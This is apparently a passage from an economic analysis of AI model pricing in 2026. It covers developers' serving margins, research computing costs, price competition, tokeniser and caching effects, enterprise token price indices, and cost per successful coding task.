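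The 85% margin excludes the cost of staff who run the service and help customers, and any commission that Anthropic pays to the cloud companies, through which it makes about 48% of its sales. If, for illustration, those companies kept a fifth of those sales and Anthropic counted that as a marketing cost, the true margin would be about ten percentage points lower. The division of computing costs between research and customers is also a matter of judgement. A company needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and researchers can use the spare ones at quieter times. Charging those hours to research makes serving customers look cheaper, even though the company may have rented the chips for that purpose.

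The margin also covers only the first half of the year. The third quarter's margin would still be 63% if all $5.0 billion of that quarter's short-term computing served customers, on top of the first half's average of $1.2 billion a quarter. This assumption is deliberately harsh.

### OpenAI and the smaller developers

OpenAI was much further from covering its costs in 2025 than Anthropic was in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13.07 billion, or $2.60 spent for every dollar of revenue, compared with $1.04 for Anthropic. Zitron reported OpenAI's audited figures and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

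These totals don't show that OpenAI lost money on its tokens. About half of its $16 billion computing bill went to research and development, which leaves about $8 billion for serving users, well below revenue. But research computing accounts for only part of the company's losses. Without it, OpenAI would still have spent about $26 billion, twice its revenue. Some of the $18 billion that didn't go to computing presumably paid researchers, which is also an investment in future models, but the totals don't show how much.

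OpenAI's accounts may understate the cost of its tokens. About half of its costs went to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Microsoft gains when OpenAI grows, so it has a reason to charge OpenAI less than the market price. If it did, Microsoft's shareholders paid some of the cost of OpenAI's tokens.

The table compares these figures with Epoch AI's breakdown for three developers. Epoch AI took Anthropic's 2025 figures from press reports of year-end projections and calls them somewhat speculative, though the revenue figure was within 2% of what Anthropic later filed. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents for their share sales.

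| Developer and period | Revenue | Computing for serving | Computing for research | Revenue left after serving | Revenue per dollar of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 40% | $0.66 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $2.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 85% | $1.82 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 40% | About $0.80 |
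| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $38 million | $142 million | 28% | $0.29 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $9 million | $183 million | 67% | $0.14 |

All of these companies earned enough to cover the cost of serving their models, but in 2025 none earned enough to cover all its computing costs, and the smaller developers fell furthest short. Z.ai had a better serving margin than OpenAI but earned only 14 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, because its sales were tiny compared with its research spending. A developer has to pay for much of its research no matter how few customers it has.

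At least some of the jump in Anthropic's margin from 40% to 85% is probably real. Revenue per dollar of serving cost rose about fourfold between the two periods, and SemiAnalysis reports a nearly fourfold rise in revenue per megawatt. But the jump is suspiciously large. The company may have changed what it counts as serving, or the press reports may have used a different definition.

### Free users and flat fees

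An average margin can hide users who cost more than they pay, most obviously those who pay nothing. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, by Sacra's count, and most have no subscription. SemiAnalysis says free users reduce OpenAI's overall margin but doesn't say by how much, and reports of the 2025 accounts don't give a separate figure either.

Serving free users could be a large expense for OpenAI, since each dollar a year spent per free user adds up to nearly $1 billion a year. If free users accounted for half of the $8 billion that OpenAI spent on serving in 2025, the company spent $4 billion serving paying customers and kept 69% of its revenue after that cost, compared with about 39% when free users are included. Its margin on tokens can therefore look poor or good depending on whether an analyst treats free use as a cost of serving or as advertising. Either way, money from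 paying customers or investors covers the cost of free use.

Subscribers pay a flat fee, so the heaviest users can cost the provider more than they pay. People often exaggerate these losses by valuing a subscriber's tokens at list price instead of at what they cost to serve. If serving costs 15% of the list price, a subscriber who pays $200 a month has to use about $1,300 worth of tokens a month at list price before the provider loses money. Some programmers with agents running all day may well do that. Subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the company's average margin could still be high if subscriptions only broke even.

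A provider may also sell at a loss to win a customer who will spend more later. By September 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. A provider that expects growth like that could lose 50 cents on a customer's first dollar and earn back many times that amount over the next year. SemiAnalysis analysts say OpenAI has been offering discounts to Anthropic's customers. Such discounts may not pay off if customers can easily switch back. Spellbook, a legal software company, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

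### How development costs reach the price

Competition may prevent a company from setting prices that repay what it spent developing a model. Suppose two labs have each spent $500 million training equally good models that cost 10 cents a task to serve. If one charges 60 cents to recover its training costs, the other can charge 50 and take its customers. Each lab gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to 10 cents, because the $500 million is already spent whatever they charge. Economists therefore say that a sunk cost, one a firm can no longer avoid, doesn't set a competitive price.

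Development costs still affect prices in the long run. A lab that expects to sell its next model at barely more than serving cost has no reason to train it. Some labs then drop out, and those that remain can charge more.

A lab with a better model than anyone else's doesn't have to match the lowest price. For a customer who makes one attempt at each task, the limit is

highest price for the better model = rival's price + extra chance of success × value of the task

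If a task is worth $50 and a rival's model completes it 70% of the time for $1 per attempt, a model that succeeds 80% of the time is worth up to $6 per attempt. If the rival improves to 78%, that maximum drops to $2. A small lead can therefore support a price many times the serving cost on valuable work, but the premium shrinks as the rival catches up, even if the leader's costs don't change.

Rivals with open weights tighten this limit, because companies that host an open model have no training costs to recover and sell it at close to the cost of serving. Customers can also build on an open model. Sacra notes that Cursor, whose coding tool competes with Claude Code, built its own model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In some tests, the best open models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in late 2026, so a leading lab has roughly that long to earn back what it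 spent on a new ability.

Anthropic's customers do switch to new models about that fast. According to Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis, about 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue came from models released since April, which were less than six months old. This is consistent with customers paying mainly for a model's lead over others.

Anthropic's figures support the argument that losses are an investment. It kept about $13.9 billion after serving costs in the first half of 2026, more than three times what it spent on computing for research in all of 2025. But a model earns most of its money within half a year, so the company has to keep developing new ones. If it stopped, it would save billions at once but then lose its ability to charge more than the hosts of open models. The critics are therefore right to count development as a continuing cost of the business, even though it isn't part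 of the cost of serving a token.

The time a developer needs to recover its research computing is

months to recover ≈ research computing ÷ monthly revenue left after serving

At the rates in the table, Anthropic needed under three months of 2026 sales to cover six months of research computing. Z.ai needed about five years of sales to cover six months of it, and MiniMax needed about seven years to cover nine months of it. Fast growth can shorten those periods greatly, as it did for Anthropic. Without it, investors would have to keep paying for the research behind models that customers get at close to serving cost.

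### What price cuts do to the money for research

Anthropic estimates that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Greater use and other changes added about $6 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Without the lower prices and discounts, it would have been $1.78, so they explain only a sixth of the fall.

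The fourth quarter will be a harder test, because much of the autumn's price war, which cut Anthropic's token prices by 49%, came after September. To keep the same amount of money for everything other than serving, its customers would have to use more tokens:

growth in use needed = serving margin ÷ (serving margin − price cut)

If a company with an 85% margin cuts its price by 49%, use has to grow about 2.4-fold to leave the same amount of money after serving costs. If the cost of serving each token also halves, use still has to double. The money left over will soon have to grow, because Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than it does now. Williams (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the company's yearly revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for those commitments.

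At first-half volumes, Anthropic could have cut its prices by about 85% before its revenue fell below the computing cost of serving customers. A 45% cut would have left enough to cover its total computing bill but nothing for staff, and a cut of about 10% would have eliminated the adjusted profit it reported. If prices fall faster than use and efficiency grow, companies will be under pressure to cut development spending long before they have to serve tokens at a loss.

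## What users pay per token, per task and in total

A buyer's bill for AI is the product of four numbers:

bill = price per token × tokens per attempt × attempts per task × number of tasks

In 2026 the average price companies paid per token fell steeply, but the newest models became more expensive, and many bills rose because companies used far more tokens. By September, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. According to another company's figures, the price businesses paid per token fell to a quarter of its previous level in a year. If both figures held for the same customers, they were using 9 × 4 = 36 times as many tokens. A bill depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used. Cheaper methods, longer reasoning, scarce chips and investors' money don't all affect the same one, so an explanation can be right about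 either while the bill moves the other way.

### List prices from 2023 to 2026

The latest prices in the table come mainly from the developers' pages: OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Most older prices come from Du, UsagePricing (2026), PE Collective's *Anthropic API Pricing* (2026) and Price Per Token's *Google API Pricing (Updated 2025)* (2025). Each pair gives the price in dollars per million input tokens, then per million output tokens. All are launch prices except those for Gemini 1.5 and 2.5, which come from later lists.

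| Line of models | 2023–2024 | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leading model | GPT-4 (March 2023) $30 / $60; GPT-4o (May 2024) $5 / $15 | GPT-5 (August) $1.25 / $10 | GPT-5.4 (March) $2.50 / $15; GPT-5.5 (by May) $5 / $30 | GPT-6.2 Astra $8 / $40 |
| Claude Fable | – | – | Fable 5 (June) $10 / $50 | Fable 5.2 $8 / $40 |
| Claude Opus | Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) $15 / $75 | Opus 4.5 (November) $5 / $25 | Opus 4.7 (by May) $5 / $25 | Opus 5.5 $4 / $20 |
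| Claude Sonnet | Claude 3 Sonnet (March 2024) $3 / $15 | Sonnet 4 (May) $3 / $15 | Sonnet 4.6 $3 / $15 | Sonnet 5.5 $2 / $10 |
| Claude Haiku | Haiku 3 (March 2024) $0.25 / $1.25 | Haiku 4.5 (October) $1 / $5 | Haiku 4.5 $1 / $5 | Haiku 5.5 $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Gemini Pro, then Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.5 Pro $1.25 / $5 | 2.5 Pro $1.25 / $10 | 3.1 Pro $2 / $12 | 4 Carbon $4 / $20 |
| Gemini Flash | 1.5 Flash $0.075 / $0.30 | 2.5 Flash $0.30 / $2.50 | 3.5 Flash $1.50 / $9 | 3.8 Flash $0.75 / $3.75 (introductory) |

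Assuming three input tokens for each output token, the price of OpenAI's leading model fell 91% in under two and a half years, from $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 to $3.44 for GPT-5. It then rose with almost every release, reaching $20 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, before falling to $16 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But a customer who moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Sol, which is cheaper than Astra, pays only 60% more for input and the same for output, at $2 and $10 per million tokens.

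Anthropic cut the price of Opus by almost three-quarters and put a new tier above it. A customer who always bought Anthropic's best generally available model paid $15 per million input tokens until November 2025, $5 until June 2026, then $10 for Fable, and now pays $8. The June increase came from the new tier, since Anthropic didn't raise the price of any existing model. Fable 5 launched at less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic had introduced in April, so the launch was a price cut for the few customers with access to Mythos.

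Many Opus customers had little reason to pay for Fable. eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a coding test, at half the cost per task. Opus 5 also cost half as much per token, so the two models must have used about the same number of tokens per task.

Google's new models have usually cost more than the ones they replaced. From Gemini 1.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the input price rose 20-fold and the output price 30-fold. The newer model is far more capable, but a customer who moved to each new Flash model on release would have seen only price increases. Google also doubled the price of a model already on sale, Gemini 4 Carbon, from $2 for input and $10 for output to $4 and $20 when a promotion ended on 30 November 2026. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double in the same way on 1 January.

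*The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) interprets the price increases up to May as the end of a subsidy, reasoning that companies cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and raise them when cash is tight. But OpenAI and Anthropic cut most of their prices in the autumn, when they were spending more on computing than ever, so tight cash can't be the whole explanation.

### When the same text becomes more tokens

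Each model comes with a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into tokens. A developer who changes the tokeniser changes the real price:

price of a text = price per token × tokens in the text

According to eesel, Anthropic says that Claude models from version 4.7 on split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Opus 4.7 had the same list price as Opus 4.6, so the same document cost about 30% more to process. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 4.6 but about 4% more for the same document (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Sonnet 5's one-third cut in the price per token lowers the cost of the same document by only about 13%. These figures assume that the whole bill is for text of a fixed length. A newer model could still cost less per task if its reasoning is shorter.

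A cut in the price of cached input can make agents much cheaper to run even when the main list price stays the same. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept Fable 5's base price for Fable 5.1, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But it cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, according to eesel's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026).

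Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each of which adds 1,500 tokens of tool results and 500 of the agent's own writing. It reads back about 9.9 million tokens of earlier history from the cache. With Anthropic's surcharge for storing new text, the task costs:

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing 200,000 new tokens | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Writing 50,000 tokens | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Reading 9.9 million cached tokens | $9.90 | $2.48 |
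| Total | $14.90 | $7.48 |

The cost of the task halved between two models with the same list price. OpenAI made a similar change in GPT-6.2 Astra, cutting the price of cached input by 60% and all other prices by 20%.

### Why cheap and expensive models diverge

In Du's estimates, flagship prices fall much more slowly than economy and mid-range ones. The fitted line shows them halving every 3.6 years, but time explains only 3% of the variation in price, so there is hardly any trend. Du attributes this to a "reasoning premium". From late 2024, developers charged on average 31.5 times as much per token for models that reason at length as for other models.

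The premium for reasoning models was 83-fold in the third quarter of 2024. In early 2025, DeepSeek sold its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. The premium disappeared, and reasoning models cost about half as much as others. A quarter later, the premium was back at 23-fold. Du concludes that it comes from market power, since no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive to provide. Long answers fill up a server's memory and raise the cost per token, but DeepSeek faced the same constraint and charged a twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price.

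However, the 31.5-fold average is too high because Du compares one reasoning model per quarter with the average of that quarter's recorded ordinary models, some of which were small and cheap. It is fairer to compare o1 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI probably built it from. Per token, o1 cost six times as much as GPT-4o did at its later price of $2.50.

Du's definition of a flagship also partly determines the result. A flagship must cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a leading model whose price is cut to $5 or less leaves the tier, and the tier's prices don't include the cut. OpenAI's leading general model left the tier in 2024 and returned with GPT-6 Astra. The tier also contains only 12 prices. The list prices above still support the conclusion that flagship prices have no steady trend, because OpenAI's prices fell and then rose, Opus prices fell, and Google's rose.

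Du dates the faster price cuts to May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and DeepSeek released V2 at $0.14, and attributes them to competition. The timing is plausible, but Du tested many dates and kept the one with the strongest break, so the reported p-value of 0.005 is too small and overstates the evidence.

A model's training cost is at most loosely related to its price per token. Across 18 models, Du finds that a 1% higher training cost is associated with a 0.43% higher price. The figure falls to 0.13% when models are compared only with others from the same company, which suggests that some companies both spend more on training and charge more.

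### The prices that companies pay

*Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (Noren, 2026) compares the average price Ramp's customers paid across the major providers at two points a year apart. Ramp handles business spending, so it can measure what its customers pay, which depends on the models they buy as well as on list prices.

The data company Silicon Data publishes a daily index of the price paid for tokens across more than 400 models, weighted by spending (Salas, *LLM Token Expenditure Index*). Enterprise DNA's *LLM token prices have fallen almost 60% since May* reports that the index fell from a peak of about $2.07 per million tokens in May 2026 to $0.97 on 31 August, although those figures give a fall of 53%. While the index was falling, the list price of the newest model rose with Fable 5 in June, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

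Such an index can fall without any price cut if customers switch to cheaper models. Suppose they buy half their tokens at $3 and half at $0.30, and the expensive model's share of tokens then drops to a quarter. The plain average price falls 41%, but the average weighted by spending falls only 14%, because most of the money still goes to the expensive model. If Silicon Data's index works as Salas describes, a shift in tokens towards cheap models would have to be very large to explain a 53% fall on its own. Some of the fall probably came from lower prices on models that companies spend heavily on.

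The growth of agents can also lower the average price per token. On Fable 5.1, a short question with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 3.5 cents, or $23 per million tokens. The 100-step task above costs $7.48 on the same model but uses over 10 million tokens, most of them cached, so it averages $0.74 per million. A company that switched from such questions to such tasks would pay 97% less per token on average, but more than 200 times as much per job. If Ramp and Silicon Data count cached tokens, some of the fall they measure comes from this shift to agents.

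Fortune (2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, attributed the index's fall to a "bifurcation" between leading models, which a few technology-heavy companies can afford, and the everyday AI that everyone else uses. The article adds that tokens are starting to trade like interchangeable commodities such as salt or wheat. This may describe the bottom of the market, but tokens from leading models are not interchangeable with cheaper ones, since Anthropic charges 80 times as much for a Fable 5.2 token as for a Haiku 5.5 token.

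### Growing use and growing bills

In mid-2026, companies' complaints about their AI bills became a business problem for the developers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* quotes Sam Altman calling corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far." It also cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. The survey measured savings rather than AI bills, but a company that saves little will look harder at what it pays.

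The article cites a consultant who said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's accounts. Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $185 million a month each. The accidental bill would have been well over twice that average.

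Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from a small number of customers with large bills. Over the year to September, more than 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each, and about $2.2 million on average. Roughly 40 million smaller customers paid about $230 each. Stories about runaway costs are therefore usually about a few thousand organisations, many of which run agents.

Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the agent program OpenClaw, disclosed that 100 coding agents used $1.3 million of OpenAI tokens in 30 days. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports 603 billion tokens over 7.6 million requests, or about 79,000 tokens per request. That is far more than an agent is likely to write, so most of the tokens were probably history and files that the agents read repeatedly. The average price was $2.16 per million tokens, but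 it would have been about $0.50 without "fast mode", a quicker service at a higher rate. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the cost at $13,000 a month per agent, or $3,000 without fast mode. OpenAI paid the bill, so these figures show how much agents can use when nobody has to economise.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using over $600 of tokens a day at list prices. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000, about seven times what an engineer at $120 an hour would charge for the day. Agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than the staff. Epoch AI estimated from the same data that this token spending had recently been doubling roughly every month.

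Some of that growth may come from higher prices instead of more tokens. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending stays near $160 into July and then climbs to about $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Astra's list price was 2.5 times the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CloudZero. If researchers moved all their work from Sol to Astra, and OpenAI valued it at Astra's list price, the switch alone would raise daily spending from $160 to $400. Token use would then need to grow only 1.5-fold to explain the rest of the rise to $600. OpenAI's actual cost is lower than these figures because it pays for the computing, not the list price.

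### One coding task on two models

For someone with a task to finish, what matters is the cost of a success:

cost per success = (token cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

This assumes that each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, which cost $0.50 on Opus 5.5 and $1.00 on Fable 5.2 at list prices without caching. For success rates, one can use the models' scores on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of difficult programming, which Anthropic puts at 45.5% for Opus 5.5 and 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

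| | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for one attempt | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Success rate | 45.5% | 49.1% |
| Cost per success, free automatic check | $1.10 | $2.04 |
| Cost per success, $10 check by a person | $23.08 | $22.40 |

Opus is the better buy if a program can test the result for nothing, but if an engineer spends five minutes on each attempt, at $120 an hour, Fable is slightly cheaper. The cheap model stops being cheaper when its success rate falls below

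success rate of the expensive model × (cheap attempt + check) ÷ (expensive attempt + check)

If checking is free, Opus's break-even success rate is 49.1% × 0.50 ÷ 1.00, or about 25%, far below its actual rate. If a check costs $10, the break-even rate is about 47%, just above Opus's actual rate. At their actual success rates, the two models cost the same when a check costs about $5.80, or three minutes of the engineer's time.

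An even cheaper model saves little when a person has to check the work. The same session costs 1.25 cents on Haiku 5.5, an eightieth of what it costs on Fable. If checking were free, Haiku would be cheaper than Fable even if it succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but if each check cost $10, it would have to succeed about 45% of the time. Companies that can test results automatically should therefore gain most from cheap models, while those that rely on human reviewers should care more about reliability than token price.

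Real tasks on FrontierCode probably use far more tokens than this session. If both models used 20 times as many, Opus would still be cheaper as long as a check cost less than about $116, or nearly an hour of the engineer's time. But if Opus used twice as many tokens as Fable, an attempt with either would cost the same, and Fable would be cheaper overall, whatever a check cost.

Retries may help less than the formula implies, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. A customer can limit repeated failures by trying the cheap model once and switching to the expensive one if it fails. If the expensive model does as well on the remaining tasks as it does overall, this saves money whenever the cheap model's success rate is above the same break-even point. It saves less if the tasks the cheap model fails are also hard for the expensive one.

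The newest model can also become cheaper per task. Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% on the same test and cost $1.25 for the same session, or $3.86 per success. Less than three months later, Fable 5.2 cost $2.04 per success, which is 47% less. The lower price explains less than half of that fall.

### Which data would separate the four accounts

The falling price per token of Sol, Sonnet and Haiku is consistent with cheaper methods and competition driving prices. The price of the best model depends more on its lead over rivals. Google's doubling of Carbon's price on 1 December could be the end of a subsidy, a response to scarce chips or the end of an ordinary introductory offer. Google's serving cost per token would help distinguish these explanations, but Google doesn't publish it.

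Discounts for customers willing to wait may indicate how scarce computing capacity is. OpenAI charges 30% less for eligible work that can take up to two hours and 40% less for work that can take up to eight. If a shortage at busy hours keeps the standard price up, these discounts should shrink when capacity becomes plentiful. Providers can also set discounts for marketing reasons, so testing this would require comparing several providers' discounts over time, alongside chip rental prices.

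Longer reasoning and agents raise the number of **tokens per attempt**. Measuring the tokens used on comparable real jobs, with cached input, new input and output counted separately, would show whether output rises on jobs of the same size, as Ord's argument implies, or only because companies assign bigger jobs. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) draws on a very large record of use by companies and developers, who it reports are behaving differently. Such records would also need to include which jobs succeeded.

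Models need fewer **attempts per task** as they improve, whether through better methods or more computing. OpenAI found that its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July 2026. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once. Companies pay for that help in wages, so their spending on tokens can understate what a finished task costs.

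The four accounts don't directly address how the number of tasks will respond to prices, although this term can outweigh all the others. Carbon's price doubled while the model stayed the same, so it offers a cleaner test than a new release, where the model improves as the price changes. If customers cut their use by less than half, they will spend more on Carbon than before. Comparing Carbon's token use in November and December with that of rival models would show how much of the growth in AI use depends on low prices.
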